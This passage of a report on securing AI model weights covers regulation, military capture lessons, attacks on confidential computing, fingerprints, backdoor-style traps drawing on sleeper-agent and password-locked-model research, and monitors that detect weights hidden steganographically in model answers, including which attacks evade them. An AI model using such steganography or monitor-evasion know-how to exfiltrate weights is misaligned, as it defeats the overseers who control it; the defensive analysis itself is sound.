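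The experts disagreed about how much these measures would cost or achieve. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Supporters thought such limits would be highly effective and hardly noticeable in normal use, while opponents thought they would achieve little and severely harm legitimate work.

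### Should governments require it?

Neuberger thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more." The economic argument for this is fairly strong. A developer pays the full cost of its security, but much of the harm from a theft would fall on others, such as the owners of networks the thief attacks with the model. A developer that slows down to protect its weights may also lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule for all developers would remove that disadvantage, at least among companies in the same country.

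OpenAI also wants governments to require developers, companies that host and deploy models, and the people who use them to each secure the systems they control. No one has yet decided how strict this requirement would be, which makes it easier to support.

Existing laws leave the level of protection largely open. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. Neither law specifies a RAND level, and a company at SL3 could argue that it complies with both. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on federal agencies to help developers guard against hackers and insiders, but it placed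 no legal duty on the companies.

Opponents of a strict standard can point to RAND's report, which describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that has to satisfy a list may spend its effort on the list instead of its own weak points. The experts also disagree about SL4 and SL5, so a government could force companies to pay for measures that don't work. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible for the time being, so a law requiring it would have effectively banned the models it covered.

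A national rule would also slow only the developers it applied to. If heavier security delayed American developers by as many months as they lead the best open-weight models, they could lose that lead even if no weights were stolen. This argument depends on how long the delay would be, which the experts could not agree on either. It is weakest for the measures the companies still need to reach a solid SL3, since those are fairly well understood and would cost much less than an isolated network.

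Governments could help as well as regulate. Rosen says developers would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. RAND likewise expects that developers would need the national security community's help to reach SL5, because some of the attack methods they would have to stop are known only to intelligence agencies.

A law could also require a test instead of a list of measures. Outside specialists with access to the company's systems would try to steal the weights, and a regulator would see the results. RAND already includes attacks by an elite external team at SL3 and repeated attempts to extract the weights at SL4. This would answer Anthropic's complaint that its assessors had not seen inside the company. However, passing would show only that the company could stop those testers, who would probably have fewer people, less time and fewer zero-days than a state.

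## Which protections against capture work for model weights?

Encryption is the military protection that carries over best to model weights, because a thief who copies an encrypted file without its key cannot run the model. Armies also destroy equipment before an enemy can take it, cut off the supply of spare parts and plant traps in it, but these measures work less well against someone who holds a perfect copy. Developers have one defence that armies lack, because weights are so large that a developer can hope to notice the transfer or slow it down.

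### Destroying equipment before the enemy gets it

On January 23, 1968, North Korean gunboats attacked and seized the USS Pueblo, an American spy ship. The crew tried to burn, smash or throw overboard the ship's code machines, manuals and intelligence reports. They mostly failed, partly because their equipment for destroying secrets was inadequate (Prados and Cheevers, *USS Pueblo*, 2014). A few days later, an aircraft flew from North Korea to Moscow with almost 800 pounds of cargo, which American officials suspected came from the ship.

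The crew damaged only 5 percent of the electronic gear beyond repair or use, according to Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025). The same article cites an NSA assessment that up to 80 percent of the 539 classified documents and pieces of equipment were compromised. The 80 percent figure may be a rough estimate. In NSA's *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment*, an internal history, a Navy briefer gives the same figure in February 1969 and calls it "my quick and dirty assessment."

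The US Navy had a similar failure 33 years later. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3E spy plane over the South China Sea, and the spy plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. According to The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017), the crew spent about half of the 40 minutes between the collision and the landing preparing to bail out or come down in the sea. Only one of the 24 people on board had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. They had no shredder and the fire axe was too blunt, so they tore up paper by hand, stamped on laptops and bent them over a chair. They smashed the screens and controls of the listening equipment but left the most important parts, the tuners and signal processors.

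In *EP-3E Collision* (2001), the American Cryptologic Assessment Team concluded that the crew had had enough time to throw everything sensitive out of the aircraft, and mainly blamed poor training. The team also warned that destruction methods had not kept up with "an era where capabilities reside in software, not hardware." Breaking a laptop's screen, for example, usually leaves the disk readable.

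Destruction works better when the owner can come back with explosives. In August 2025 a damaged wire cut off the fuel to an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Middle East, and its crew, flying it from South Dakota, glided it to a hard landing. American forces recovered the sensitive equipment and demolished the rest (White, 2026, *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*). They also destroyed two special-operations aircraft lost in Iran in April 2026. In these cases the Americans knew where the wrecks were and could reach them before anyone had studied them for long.

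An AI developer could also destroy the model weights in its data centre if armed attackers were about to enter. If the copies on its disks were encrypted, staff would only have to erase the key, which takes seconds, and cutting the power would clear the copies in the machines' memory. This is much quicker than smashing the hardware, but the company would need another copy elsewhere to keep its model. These measures don't help if a thief has already taken a copy.

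### Locks, codes and keys

In both captures, the code machines were much better protected than the other equipment. A code machine scrambles messages according to a key, a secret setting, and an enemy who has the machine without the key can't read them. The United States expected to lose some machines, so it changed the keys at least once a day. After the Pueblo's capture, it replaced the keys at once. NSA's *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise of Technical or Personnel of the Pueblo* estimated that, at worst, the captors could read the few messages to and from the ship.

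The same approach limited the damage in 2001. The EP-3E's crew left 16 keys on board, but the United States replaced almost all the compromised keys within 15 hours of the landing. The exception was a worldwide key for checking GPS data, which took nearly two weeks to replace because 250,000 users had to change it. The Cryptologic Assessment Team rated the damage to American codes as low and the damage to tactical eavesdropping on China as medium. It recommended treating the eavesdropping equipment like the code machines, by assuming an enemy would get it and making sure the information would stay safe anyway.

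This protection fails if somebody gives away the keys. The NSA had counted on the Soviets having the machines without the keys, but when North Korea took the Pueblo, a US Navy radio specialist named John Walker had recently begun selling American codes to the Soviet Union. His spy ring continued for 18 years, and the keys it supplied let the Soviets read highly classified messages, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the capture.

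From the early 1960s, the United States fitted code locks called permissive action links to nuclear weapons it kept in Europe, where allied troops helped to guard some of them. A locked weapon will not arm until someone enters the right code, and later versions disable themselves after too many wrong attempts. Designers put the lock deep inside the weapon so that a thief can't simply wire around it. There is no public record of anyone stealing a locked weapon, so the locks have apparently never been tested against a real thief. A state with a laboratory and plenty of time could probably remove the nuclear material and build a different bomb with it.

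Anti-tamper features are designed to keep a captor from studying or using a device. For example, a sensor may erase the keys when someone opens the case, or a coating may destroy the chip beneath it when someone peels it off. In the recent drone captures, such protection was either missing, as in the Molniya, or reportedly defeated, as in the Hornet. A captor can work on a device for months and may have spares to practise on.

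### How a developer can lock its weights

A developer can easily encrypt weights that are sitting on a disk. The difficulty is that a chip needs the decrypted numbers to run the model, so a thief who controls the machine could copy them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by letting a machine use the weights without letting its administrators see them. It works in several steps:

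1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate server.
2. The machine that will run the model starts a protected virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. The processor encrypts this virtual machine's memory with a key that the rest of the machine never receives.
3. The processor calculates a short code from the software it has loaded, which would change if anyone had altered the software. It signs this code with a key that can be traced back to its manufacturer. The AI chip produces a signed report of its own.
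4. A checking service compares both reports with the values for approved hardware and software. This check is called attestation.
5. If everything matches, the developer's server sends the key, and the protected virtual machine decrypts the weights.

NVIDIA describes this procedure for its own chips and says that the check normally happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow down individual requests. On its newer Blackwell chips, the connections between processors also carry only encrypted data, so the weights are protected wherever they travel inside the system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the whole arrangement. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, worked on such designs in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). The firm presents them as a way to protect both model weights and users' data.

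An encrypted weights file is like a captured code machine, useless without the key. But the key to the weights opens the whole model rather than one day's messages, and changing it later makes no difference to a thief who has already decrypted a copy. Attestation can show which software a machine is running, but not whether that software has a flaw that lets an attacker in.

### Attacks on the locks

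In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke several links in this chain. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory to observe the encrypted data passing between them. The setup cost under $1,000, although earlier researchers had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000.

The encryption always turned the same data, in the same place, into the same scrambled text. Chuang and colleagues used these repetitions to work out a key that Intel processors use to sign their reports, which let them make any machine look like a protected one. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting a report from a different computer while running their own programs without protection. The attack became public in October 2025, a few weeks after two others that worked on older memory, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel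 Attack* (2025).

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a board built from $159 worth of parts that drops some of the data a processor sends to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The processor can verify that its memory is encrypted but not that it is up to date. On Intel machines, the researchers used this to read a protected virtual machine's memory and to forge the report meant to prove that a machine is trustworthy. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one short visit to install the board. As The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) points out, TEE.fail could only observe memory traffic and had to slow the memory down to do so. DDRop works at full speed.

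Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD processors that can also forge attestation reports. Another attack, *SKYFALL*, recovers data from AMD's protected virtual machines. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a problem in the connection over which a user checks a remote machine. The user can verify a genuine machine but send data to another one, and none of seven methods of tying the check to the connection prevented this. A developer might therefore send the key to its weights to a thief.

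Most of these attacks target the main processor, not the AI chip, but they still matter for AI. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the protected virtual machine holds the sensitive code and data before they reach the AI chip, and also configures the chip. Intel and AMD consider the attack by Chuang and colleagues out of scope and expect customers to use data centres they trust. Intel has indicated that no update can fix the memory encryption in its current processors.

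None of these teams stole the weights of a leading model. The hardware still adds a useful barrier in a well-guarded building, because a hacker working from another country can't install a circuit board, although a bribed technician could install one in minutes. Chuang and colleagues suggest sending secrets only to specific processors known to be in secure places. This would help a developer that rents space in other companies' data centres, but it would do little for a drone, because a captor has plenty of time to take it apart.

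### Cutting off parts and chips

Iran's F-14 fighters show that a weapon can stay in use for decades after its supplier stops supporting it. Iran had received 79 of these American aircraft by its 1979 revolution, after which the United States stopped supplying parts. Iran flew the F-14 throughout its war with Iraq in the 1980s and was still flying some in June 2022, when one crashed near Isfahan. It took parts from grounded aircraft, bought others on the black market and learned to make some itself. It also developed its own missile, the Fakour-90, from the American Phoenix that came with the aircraft.

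The United States took this seriously enough to stop selling surplus F-14 parts in 2007, soon after its navy retired the aircraft, and to shred many of the old airframes. The embargo was meant to ground Iran's F-14s, but it mostly made the fleet smaller and more expensive to run. Many of the aircraft could not fly at any given time, and those that could fell further behind newer fighters.

Model weights don't wear out, so a thief needs no spare parts, but does need chips to run the model. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. These controls can limit how many copies of a stolen model run at once, but they are unlikely to prevent its use altogether, because one server can run dozens of agents. It is very hard to stop someone from smuggling one server, as Russia's supply of Nvidia modules for its drones suggests.

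An embargo on chips would do more to stop a thief from building the next model than from running the stolen one. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, equivalent to thousands of AI chips running for a year. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief who can't buy enough chips for training might still have enough to run the stolen model.

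Chips are also easier to replace than F-14 parts. After 2006, only Iran still flew the F-14, so any order for its parts was suspicious. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and a thief could rent some through a front company. The cloud provider would see that a customer was running a large model but might not know whose model it was.

### Fingerprints

A fingerprint could help a developer tell whether a suspect model was copied from its own. The simplest kind needs no preparation. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a developer who obtains the suspect file can compare its weights with the original's. Without the file, the developer has to ask the model questions and look for familiar answers, which is how users recognised Miqu.

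A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give a particular odd answer to a secret phrase that nobody would type by accident. If a suspect model gives the same answer, it is almost certainly a copy. Jiashu Xu and colleagues planted fingerprints in 11 language models for *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) and found that the fingerprints survived further fine-tuning. This is plausible, because ordinary fine-tuning data would never include the phrase and so would not train the model to answer it differently.

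A thief who knows that the developer uses fingerprints could also block strange requests, check each answer with a second model, or train a new model on the stolen one's ordinary answers. The new model would probably not inherit the fingerprint phrase, though it might also be less capable. Fingerprints do not harm the developer's customers, but they help identify a stolen model only if the developer can query it. A criminal selling access to the model would have to allow such queries, but an intelligence agency running it on a closed network would not.

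### Traps

During the Vietnam War, American special forces ran an operation called Eldest Son, in which they slipped exploding cartridges into the enemy's ammunition supplies. They typically hid one bad round among many good ones, so it was hard to find. Nobody knows how many weapons the operation destroyed, but part of the aim was to make enemy soldiers distrust their own rifles. It also endangered Americans, whose commanders had to warn them against using captured ammunition. The malware that Russians say they found in Ukrainian drones would be a modern version of this tactic.

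The owner of an AI model could train it to misbehave in a thief's hands, but it is hard to make the model detect that it has been stolen. One option is to train it to hide much of its ability unless a request includes a password, which the developer's own software always adds. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) tested models like this, though to study hidden abilities, not theft. Training on a few good examples of the locked task was often enough to restore the ability. A password would therefore stop a thief only briefly, because the thief would notice the poor performance and train the model to do better.

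Misbehaviour that appears only rarely is harder to remove. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and code with security flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of standard safety training and persisted most in the largest models. When the researchers trained a model against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour, it sometimes learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely instead of losing the behaviour. A thief who did not know the trigger would have the same trouble removing the behaviour from a stolen model.

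That might make a trap more durable than the same model's safety training, which a thief can see and therefore attack directly. It might also survive better than the tamper-resistant training researchers have tried so far. But Hubinger and colleagues did not test a thief who suspected a trap and had months to search the model's internal activity for it. Heavy retraining for a new purpose could also accidentally damage the trap, and the developer would never find out.

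Traps are much more dangerous to the developer's own users than fingerprints are. Customers normally use the same weights that a thief would steal, so a trap would be in every copy. If an employee leaked the trigger, anyone could set off the trap by hiding the trigger in an email or web page that a customer's agent would read. If the model instead needs a password to work properly, a faulty software update could leave the password out and make the service fail for everyone. Training a model to misbehave in one situation can also make it misbehave in others, as happened in the experiments on emergent misalignment. A developer could avoid these risks by putting the trap only in a separate copy kept as bait, but it wouldn't affect a thief who took the real copy.

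### Limits on outgoing data

Militaries have no close equivalent of the last protection, which limits how much data can leave. A captor takes an aircraft all at once, whereas a thief has to send weights out over a network a little at a time. If a developer lets only one gigabyte a day leave the machines that hold a one-terabyte model, the transfer takes about 1,000 days, and the model will be badly out of date by then.

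Such a limit suits a training or research cluster, which has little reason to send out much data, but not a public service. The server in the earlier example writes 207 million tokens a day, or 0.8 gigabytes of text at about four bytes per token. A service with 10,000 such servers would send out more than eight terabytes a day in ordinary answers.

A thief who had taken over these servers could hide the weights in the model's answers. Long strings of numbers would be easy to notice, so the thief would use steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. Suppose "big" and "large" are about equally likely to be the model's next word. The tampered server could choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice with an ordinary customer account could then read off the digits, while anyone else would see a normal answer. Filters that look for improbable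 text would miss the message because both words are likely.

### Checking the answers

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed checking a model's answers by rerunning some of the requests. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the model, the request and the seed can therefore repeat the process and should get the same answer. The developer records all three and reruns a random sample of requests on a separate, trusted server. If the public server wrote "large" where the rerun gives "big", somebody may have tampered with the public server.

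However, honest servers don't always produce the same answer twice. Chips round their calculations slightly differently depending on their workload, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimated how likely each token was to come from an honest server with that seed, and flagged those that were too unlikely. This leaves a thief far fewer places to hide data, though near-ties can still be used.

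The check was tested on open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, a Qwen model, it reduced the hidden channel to less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing data, with a false-positive rate below 1 percent. This made theft more than 200 times slower. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The check takes less computing than running the service twice, because a server can process a finished answer several times faster than it can generate a new one, and only a sample of answers has to be checked.

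The method works only if the thief doesn't control the trusted server or the records, and doesn't know which answers the developer will check. Every message that leaves the data centre must also be an answer to a recorded request. The method doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, or from sending data through a side channel such as the timing of the answers.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) applied the 2025 rule by raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, which Rinberg and colleagues had not specifically proposed. The alarm went off on nearly every stream of honest answers. It also missed one kind of attack completely, because the thief always chose tokens to which the model assigned a high probability.

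The alternative gathers weak evidence from many answers. It works like a gambler betting that the server is dishonest, at odds that would be fair if the server were honest. Suppose a suspicious mismatch appears in 2 percent of honest answers, and the gambler starts with 1 unit. With the largest bet the method allows, each suspicious answer multiplies the money by 25.5 and each clean one halves it. If the server is honest, each answer multiplies the money by an average of 0.02 × 25.5 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 1, so the gambler expects no gain. The chance of ever reaching 200 units is then at most 1 in 200, however long the betting goes on.

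The monitor averages seven such bets, each for a different size of mismatch, and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. The researchers measured the honest rates from a sample of normal answers and allowed another 0.5 percent for measurement error. In total, a server has at most a 1 percent chance of ever causing a false alarm if its traffic stays similar to the sample.

The results depended heavily on whether the attacker knew the seed. Without it, the attacker could not tell which token an honest server would have picked, and the monitor caught every simulated attack on all four models, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker with the seed could limit its changes to tokens that were almost tied. The table gives the results for this second attacker at the fastest rate of hidden data tested on each model.

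| Model | Honest tokens that don't match the rerun | Hidden bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 0% |

The attacks escaped detection in the two models whose answers varied most even without an attack. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, so a tiny rounding difference might send a token through a different part of the model. This explanation is a guess, because the test covered only four models. Keeping the seed from a compromised server would be a strong defence, but an awkward one because the server normally uses the seed to pick each token.

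Even the attacks that escaped would be a poor way to steal a large model. At 0.03 bits per token, a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens. An accomplice who bought that many at Fable's July 2026 price would pay roughly $13 billion, though free accounts or a way to read other customers' answers would reduce the bill. An encryption key is much easier to send, because it is often only 256 bits long and would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers. A thief who had already copied the encrypted weights from a backup, and who could reach the key on a compromised server, could send the key out this way and decrypt the weights.
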